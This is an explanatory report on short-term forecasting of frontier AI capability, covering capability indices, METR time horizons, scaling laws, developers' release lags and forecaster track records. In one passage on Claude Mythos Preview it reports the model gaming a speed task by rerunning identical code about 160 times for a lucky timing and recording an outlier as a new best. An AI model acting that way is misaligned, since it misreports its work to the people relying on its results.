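# Short-term forecasts of frontier AI capability, and why public discussion runs behind the state of the art

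## How AI progress is measured and what a delay of some months amounts to

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the strongest ones. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability that exists at a given date. According to data the research institute Epoch AI gathered up to September 2026, thirteen models each set a new record for general capability between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven or eight weeks.

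People who plan around AI want to know how much better the models will be in a few months or a year, and whether forecasters tend to be right about this. People who argue about AI, in research papers as much as in newspapers, rely on beliefs about what the models can do, and those beliefs take time to form and longer to spread. Without a measure of capability, nobody can score a forecast or tell whether a year-old belief is slightly dated or badly wrong.

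### Benchmarks and indices

The usual instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score one model after another. FrontierMath, for instance, is a collection of difficult mathematics problems in several tiers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier as recently as early 2026, and Claude Fable 5, which the same company released in June, reached 88%. (The 88% is for a second version of the problem set, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.)

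A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the maximum, after which it can barely distinguish between them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models and checked by the researchers, found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Scores can also rise because test questions leak into training data. A benchmark that is too hard also fails to distinguish between models. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on OpenAI's FrontierMath, though GPT-2 was much more capable.

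That last example comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, who proposed a way to join many short-lived benchmarks into one long scale. Their method gives each model a single capability, C, and each benchmark a single difficulty, D, and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, which increases from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores rise on a particular benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted all these values together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models were tested on several benchmarks, so the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

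Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines at least four benchmark scores for each model from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful, as Globaia notes. Epoch AI also refits the index as new results come in, which can shift old scores by a few points.

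In the data of 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 with nearly the same interval, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. Newer models have come out since. Extending Epoch AI's trend line to mid-November 2026 gives a score of about 168.

Ho and colleagues concede that a single index cannot fully describe capability. In their data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The ECI is a reasonable guide to how far the frontier has moved in general, but it is poor at predicting whether a given model suits a given job.

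### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed at a stated rate. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to results on over a hundred software tasks. A model is expected to succeed half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon. Its 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability.

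GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure refers to how long tasks take human experts, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the human times are closer to what a new hire would need than to what someone who knows the project would need.

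By May 2026 the measure was near its ceiling. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

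### What makes a forecast checkable

A checkable forecast names a target, a date and a rule for deciding the outcome. "AI will soon do serious mathematics" can't be proved wrong because it has no date or test. A checkable version is "a model that outsiders can use will score at least 90% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath by 31 December 2026, in Epoch AI's own tests". The outcome under the rule is called the forecast's resolution. The rule is hard to write well. The forecaster should specify what happens if a second version of the problem set replaces the first, and the result may also depend on elicitation, which is the settings, tools and prompting that testers use to draw out what a model can do.

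Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A reader who takes both as forecasts of "human-level AI" will mistake the answers to two different questions for a 69-year disagreement.

Forecasters often give a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and a range around it. Scoring the forecast fairly requires considering both. Epoch AI's trend for mid-November 2026 has a central value of 168 and a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. If such a model came out then and scored 172, the central value would be off by four points, but the outcome would fall within the range and so be consistent with the forecast as a whole.

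Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen, so it takes many forecasts to judge. Of twenty 90% intervals, about eighteen should contain the outcome. A forecaster whose intervals contain only eleven is overconfident, even if the misses fall evenly on both sides and the medians are right on average. A forecaster is also poorly calibrated if outcomes exceed the medians nine times in ten. Twenty forecasts that all depend on the same trend provide less evidence than twenty independent ones, because one surprise can make most of them wrong. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, which is a good reason to study predictions that reach only months ahead and so resolve soon.

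### Four dates in the life of a model

A model becomes known in stages, starting with its developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks' work at the company, gives a rare view of this first stage. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than any model the public has seen. The oldest of the three models had been finished for more than three months when METR published its findings on 5 November.

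The next milestone is the day outsiders can use the model. The wait until then is the release lag, and the best model available to outsiders is the public frontier. Some outsiders get more access than others. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone, but it restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has vetted (Mediasat, *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models*, 2026). Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology.

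Most researchers can start work on a model only after its release, and the time from then until they publish is the evaluation lag. Even METR, a specialist with its tools ready, needs at least one to two weeks for a single time-horizon measurement. Its capacity is also limited. The version of its tracker whose latest entry dates from 8 May 2026 lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both released in April, among the recent models without a published horizon. Academic studies usually take much longer.

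Last, people cite the findings in public debate, and may keep citing them for years. The RAND review is an example, though the finding it cites is a survey of opinions rather than a test of a model. The review was written in early 2026 and used the most recent large survey of AI researchers available, which was conducted in 2023. For most of that year, the strongest model in Epoch AI's data was GPT-4, which scored 126 on the ECI. In February 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.

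### From months to capability

Converting a delay into lost capability requires a rate of progress. Epoch AI puts the rise of the ECI frontier at 14 points a year since September 2024, and its earlier analysis gives about 15 points a year since April 2024. The loss in ECI points is the rate multiplied by the delay. Time horizons grow by doubling, so a delay reduces them by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the delay divided by the doubling time. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's chart before the November update. METR's older estimate was seven months, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*.

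| Delay | ECI at 14–15 points a year | ECI at 8 points a year (pace before April 2024) | Time horizon, doubling every 4 months | Time horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | about 7 points | 4 points | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 14–15 points | 8 points | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | about 22 points | 12 points | 23 times | 5.9 times |

The scores of actual models support the ECI figures. In June 2026, someone whose idea of AI came from GPT-5.2 Pro, the record holder six months earlier, was picturing a model 7.4 points below Claude Fable 5. Someone still thinking of OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, was picturing one 19.8 points below, which is almost exactly the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that anchor the scale.

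On the other measure, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. If the horizon doubles every four months, a frontier model would manage tasks of about six and a half hours six months later, and tasks of more than 50 hours eighteen months later. If it doubles every seven months, those figures fall to about 4 hours and 14 hours. The choice of rate therefore matters much more over eighteen months than over six.

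All these rates are estimates, and they have changed before. The ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024, so an eighteen-month delay then amounted to roughly half as many points as it does now. Epoch AI links the faster rise since then to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and warns that its data from before 2023 are very uncertain.

The pace may be picking up again. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If 1.4 held for the frontier in general, a six-month delay would amount to about 10 points on the index, and an eighteen-month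 delay to nearly 30. There is reason to wait before adopting those numbers, because Epoch AI's public records up to June 2026 still fit a straight line, and METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The factors for time horizons depend on METR's doubling time, which is more robust than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that could change the doubling time. The measures of capability and time horizon also agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' conversion from one to the other implies that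 time horizons grow about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months, but this is not independent support because they derived the conversion partly from METR's own horizons.

How much progress a factor of 2.8 represents, however, depends on the task length it starts from. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

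Progress on benchmarks may not fully carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks with a clear right answer, and that OpenAI's data on real work inside the company show an 80% horizon that grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. One of METR's November results is consistent with this. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them to be useful. If Naam is right, the factors in the table apply to well-specified tasks such as coding problems, and a year-old picture of AI is much less misleading about work that requires judgement.

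## What developers know before the public: GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview

A developer learns about a new model before everyone else in two ways. It can estimate the model's performance from smaller training runs, and its staff can use the model after training ends but before release. The estimate is precise, but it is for a quantity that few people care about. Staff can answer almost any question about the model by using it, although they can still misjudge what they see.

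### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next word of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the data and computing power used to train it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company used such a law to forecast a model that it had not yet finished training. It had a practical reason to do so. A run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so engineers tune small models and need to know whether the results carry over. OpenAI trained a series of smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted this curve to their results:

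L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the computing power and L is the final loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much computing power the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results from it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

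Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose three small models use a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power, and finish with losses of 2.600, 2.280 and 2.024. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.320 and the second by 0.256, which is 80% as much. If every further tenfold increase achieves 80% of the one before, the next four will lower the loss by 0.205, 0.164, 0.131 and 0.105, and the large model will finish at about 1.42. (In the formula, c is 1, b is about −0.097 and a is about 0.42, with the large model's computing power counted as 1.)

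The forecast is sensitive to small errors. If the third model had finished at 2.030 instead of 2.024, the same steps would give 1.47, so an error of 0.006 in one small run causes an error of 0.05 in the forecast. This sensitivity is one reason to forecast loss, which OpenAI found less noisy than other measures.

OpenAI also tried to predict something closer to a skill. HumanEval is a set of programming problems in which a model writes a short function in the language Python and automatic tests decide whether it works. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, OpenAI fitted a second law:

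−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

E stands for the average over problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a model with a millionth of the large model's computing power solves a typical problem in 1% of its attempts, and a model with a thousandth solves it in 10%. The negative logarithms of these rates are 4.6 and 2.3, so a thousandfold increase in computing power halved the negative logarithm. Another thousandfold increase, to the large model's computing power, halves it again to 1.15, which corresponds to a pass rate of 32%.

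OpenAI registered its HumanEval predictions before training ended. It left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models solve them too rarely for a pass rate to be estimated, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published results for only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It described the other forecasts as almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. Outsiders cannot repeat the exercise because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and computing power secret.

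### Why predictable loss does not give predictable skills

The same document includes a task on which extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. The task, called hindsight neglect, comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. A model reads about a bet and its outcome and has to judge whether taking the bet was a good decision. For example, a person who accepts terrible odds and happens to win has still made a bad decision. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task. GPT-4 reversed the trend, and the smooth loss curve gave no indication that it would.

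Loss is an average over a huge number of words, and many different combinations of skills can produce the same average. OpenAI's exam results show how unevenly skills can change from one model to the next. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the 10th percentile and GPT-4 around the 90th. On the Advanced Placement exam in English language, an American school test marked from 1 to 5, both scored 2. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest scored out of 150, GPT-3.5 scored 36 and GPT-4 scored 30.

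The way a test is scored can add to the difficulty of forecasting. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models place on the wrong answers. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and one of the wrong answers 25%, while a larger model gives the right answer 30%. The larger model will get the question right if it gives that wrong answer 28%, but not if it gives it 35%. A forecaster therefore needs to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

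### Whether gains from reinforcement learning are predictable

OpenAI's two laws describe models that learned mostly from predicting text. Developers now put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power on this stage for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, and describes the methods of scaling it up as still "more art than science". If nobody can forecast the results of this stage, a developer's calculations cover a shrinking part of what makes a new model better.

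Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the problem (a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one specialised chip). They mainly trained a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They set aside 1,000 problems and regularly measured how often the model solved them. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

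R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. A model that starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60% reaches 40% at C_mid. If B is 2, it reaches 52% with twice that computing power and about 58% with four times.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, continued the run to 100,000, and found that the pass rate stayed close to the extrapolated curve. The method also worked on a larger model, where they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These are real forecasts, but they reach only two or three times as far as the data, whereas OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss reached ten thousand times as far. They also require data from the early part of the same run whose end they predict.

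They also hold only for a fixed recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs of the same recipe differed by only about 0.02. Some methods that looked better at small scale fell behind at larger scale. A developer that changes its recipe between models, as developers usually do, can't simply extend the old curve. Khatri and colleagues tested mostly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. They left to future work the long, multi-step tasks that matter most for time horizons.

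*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) is closer to what OpenAI did because it uses smaller models to forecast a larger one. The researchers fitted their formula to models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and used it to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the gains from size levelled off. With equal computing power, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at first because a smaller model can complete more training steps.

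Other results are weaker evidence that developers can forecast capability. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) reports a power law for how accurately a model predicts the next word, but the curve was only shown to fit six existing measurements closely, between training steps 100 and 1,200, not to predict new ones. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size and training settings follow power laws in computing power, though for reinforcement learning outside language models. On the published evidence, developers can forecast the later part of a reinforcement-learning run from the earlier part, but they have no tested way to forecast what a new training recipe will achieve at a vastly larger scale. Companies may have better unpublished methods.

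Researchers inside AI companies have also underestimated the pace of progress. While chatbots were notorious for miscounting the letters in "strawberry", these researchers could already see that the next models would count them correctly, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. Yet AI still improved faster than they had expected. In 2021 they were elated when a model scored 55% on a test of simple sums on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%.

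### How long developers keep their models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, a release lag of about seven months. A person who claimed in January 2023 that language models would fail the bar exam was right only about the models the public could use, because OpenAI already had one that could pass. Some outsiders knew about the model before its release, since OpenAI began recruiting experts in August 2022 and eventually had more than 50 of them test it for dangers. OpenAI also kept working on the model before launch, and it distinguishes the launched version from an early one with few safety measures.

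Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes early signs during training that the model would be very capable. Anthropic therefore held a 24-hour internal review, its first such review, to check that the model would not damage the company's systems, and opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. METR tested the model in March and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. Epoch AI also tested it before the announcement. The public first heard of the model through an accidental leak on 26 March, according to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026).

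On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but offered it only to selected organisations, about 50 by Build Fast with AI's count, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The organisations were to use it for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing. Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, a safeguard that in Anthropic's view made the release possible.

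Fable 5 is in the same class as Mythos Preview but is a different model. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 as two configurations of a new model. Fable 5 came out 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview, but ordinary users still had no access to the skills that caused the restriction.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in the summer. Reuters reported on 7 August, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), that OpenAI had disclosed the model's possible dangers. AFP reported in *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that selected customers got access from 3 September. OpenAI has also published results from an unreleased "internal frontier model", in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The same model produced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI had announced on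 8 September. The problem concerns the equations of fluid motion and is one of seven for which mathematicians have offered a million-dollar prize. Resident's *The Day Artificial Intelligence Challenged the Greatest Minds in Mathematics* (2026) still described the model as unreleased on 31 October.

| Model | Interval begins | Interval ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | about 7 months |
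| Claude Mythos class | Staff use of Mythos Preview, 24 February 2026 | Release of Fable 5, 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | Disclosure, 7 August 2026 | Start of rollout, 3 September 2026 | just under 4 weeks |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | First announced result, 8 September 2026 | Unreleased on 31 October 2026 | more than 7 weeks |
| Oldest of Anthropic's three unreleased models | End of training, summer 2026 | Unreleased on 5 November 2026 | more than 3 months |

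The intervals start from different events, so the table can't establish a trend. Only the rows for GPT-4 and Anthropic's unreleased model start from the end of training. The row for OpenAI's mathematics model starts from the day OpenAI announced the model's first result, which understates the model's age.

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety research group Redwood Research, Buck nevertheless argues that the lag has shrunk. He gives OpenAI's o1 as another example of a long delay in the past, at ten months. That figure counts from November 2023, when the project already existed under the name "Q*", so it probably includes months when OpenAI had a promising method but no finished model. Since then, Buck argues, competition has pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing, and it would now keep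 OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months.

Buck guesses that the knowledge he would gain by working at a leading AI company would be as useful as a crystal ball showing what he would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months. The median guess among company staff he asked was similar. His estimate is for a researcher with many friends in the industry, and it includes knowledge of safety methods, which he considers the most valuable part. Someone who relies on newspapers would gain more. But an employee of one company learns little about its rivals, and insiders can be as surprised as anyone. Buck cites the public reaction to ChatGPT and the quality of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, as examples.

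Buck expects the lag to grow again if one company pulls clearly ahead, because that company would be under less pressure to release anything. Such a lead could arise, for instance, if the company's AI systems speed up its own research. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* makes a similar argument and adds that some important systems may never reach the public. The last row of the table fits this worry. METR's estimate that Anthropic had been improving its models almost twice as fast since October 2025 would make it the kind of company Buck has in mind. But one company over one autumn is weak evidence, and Anthropic might have released the model a week later without anyone calling the delay unusual.

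A shorter wait also does not mean that the public is closer behind. At the slower pace of progress when OpenAI held back GPT-4, seven months amounted to nearly 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the recent pace, the three and a half months between the first staff use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 amount to a little over 4. The wait halved and the loss in capability hardly changed. (The older rate is uncertain, so the comparison is rough.)

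### Discussing a model that few people can use

The public learned about GPT-4 and gained access to it in the same month, but information about Mythos Preview came before access. Anthropic published more than 240 pages about the model on 7 April, six weeks after its staff started using it and nine weeks before the release of Fable 5. This was Anthropic's first such document for a model that it was not making generally available.

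Anthropic published evidence that people without access to Mythos Preview could debate. In one outside test, the model rediscovered four of the five key ideas in an unpublished piece of machine-learning research, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement the ideas. They also found that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic reported embarrassing failures as well. In one, the model was asked to make a program faster and ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a lucky measurement. It then recorded one outlier as a new best.

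Outsiders could check some claims about the model without access to it. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) looked into Anthropic's statement that the model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. He found the correction, dated 25 March, on OpenBSD's public list and saw in the published source code that the surrounding lines were about 27 years old. His check confirms that the flaw was real and old, but it doesn't establish how little human help the model had or verify Anthropic's figure of 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, in a test where Opus 4.6 had produced two in several hundred attempts.

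Anthropic's most interesting claim for a forecaster, that progress has sped up, is harder to check. On the company's own version of the capabilities index, progress up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model is used to date the change. Anthropic warns that few of its benchmarks are hard enough to place the new model precisely. After interviewing the people involved, it attributes the speedup to specific advances by human researchers, but it won't describe those advances. It concedes that this is its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public.

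The same document shows that people with access to a model can still misjudge it. During the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, and that in some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a human had specified. Someone who heard the early claims through a leak would have had newer information than the public but a less accurate picture.

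Mathematics should be the easiest field in which to judge a hidden model, because people can check a proof without knowing how it was produced. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October and, for some results, supplied a version in Lean, a computer language that lets a program verify each logical step. But a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two separate proofs. Later in October, OpenAI claimed to have solved part of another prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics, but withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists considered it.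 Mathematicians told the newspaper that such secrecy makes errors more likely and could create an illusion of progress.

Resident reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published a selection of the output, grouped into 372 families of results. If the proofs hold, the manuscripts show that the model can sometimes do original mathematics, but readers can't work out its success rate from them, because several manuscripts can concern one problem and OpenAI chose what to publish.

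Developers can also profit from such announcements. Molyneux, in *Highlights from the Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, points out that AI companies know the most about their models and have the strongest motive to exaggerate. On this view, Anthropic may have used scarcity to build demand for a product it would sell once it had enough computing power. The release of Fable 5 nine weeks later, at twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models, fits this explanation well. It also fits Anthropic's own account that it needed time to build safeguards, so the timing is weak evidence for either explanation.

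In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. OpenAI held back GPT-2 as a general precaution, and the model proved harmless. Zvi argues that OpenAI feared unknown effects from GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to specific attacks on specific software. Willison acknowledges that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention, but he still thought the caution was justified. Before the announcement, he had noticed security professionals raising the alarm, including maintainers of Linux and the widely used program curl, who described a sudden rise in good AI-written reports of flaws. They had no stake in Anthropic's sales, though they were describing AI tools in general and not Mythos Preview.

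The commercial argument is strongest against claims that only the developer can check, such as the cause of the jump in Anthropic's index. It is weak against the claim of a flaw in OpenBSD, because OpenBSD's maintainers have already repaired it. Commercial interest can also favor silence over publicity. AI Frontiers notes that a company with exclusive use of a system that speeds up its research has strong reason to guard that advantage. The public would then hear least about the models that most affect how fast AI improves.

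## Expert and superforecaster panels, 2021 to 2026

People outside the AI companies have to forecast from public results. Since 2021, the organisers of three projects have asked panels of outsiders for probabilities about AI and compared the answers with what happened. The panels draw mainly on domain experts, who work on AI or study it, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction, usually in geopolitics.

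### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems his research group had released. Another was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether models could recognise what happens in videos and whether they could classify images altered to fool them.

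Each forecaster gave a probability distribution. Hypermind typically pays by a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters earn the most on average by reporting what they believe. The $5,000 for each benchmark was spread over four years and 60 to 70 people, so each forecaster earned an average of only about $20 a question.

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, but the score reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). On MMLU they predicted 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results were above the forecasters' 90% intervals, far into the upper tail. The video score was 75.3%, slightly higher than the predicted 73.0%, while the score on altered images was 66.6%, lower than the predicted 70.4%.

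The forecasters had expected MATH to reach 52% only in 2025, so progress was about three years ahead of their forecast. Steinhardt had thought even that was aggressive. He also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would exceed 50.3% even in 2026.

The size of the forecasters' error in June 2022 depended on a single result. Google published its Minerva model on the day the forecasts resolved, raising the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%. If Google had published a day later, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and the scores would not have shown how far the forecasters had underestimated the technology.

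The next round went better for some forecasters. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt compared predictions made in July and August 2022 with results from June 2023. The MATH score had reached 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters were close on MATH but missed MMLU badly for the second year running, although they had up to a month longer than Steinhardt. Steinhardt acknowledges that two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill.

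The 69.6% result also shows how much a resolution rule can matter. The same paper reported a version that scored about 10 points higher, but it did not count because it was trained on forbidden data. In August 2023 other researchers reported 84.3% with a version of GPT-4 that could run code. That would not have counted either, because the designers of the MATH question had ruled out calculators.

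### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. It asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and encouraged them to persuade one another. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. A summary of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes:

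| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Any one of these misses could be bad luck, since events with a probability of 9% do happen, but luck is a less plausible explanation for all four. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' probabilities and about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters'. They were not independent, because better language models raise all four scores. With the strongest possible correlation, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. The experts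 therefore look too cautious on these questions, and the superforecasters considerably more so.

The superforecasters' first forecasts for MATH were even lower. They put the 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored, apparently because they had failed to predict Minerva. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament, but their final forecasts were still too low. At least one participant had cited Steinhardt's first results, from the earlier contest, as a warning not to underestimate progress.

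Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, which suggests that the experts' lead on AI may not reflect general forecasting skill. The lead may also partly reflect optimism, since specialists who tend to expect quick progress in their own field will look insightful when the field moves quickly. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50.

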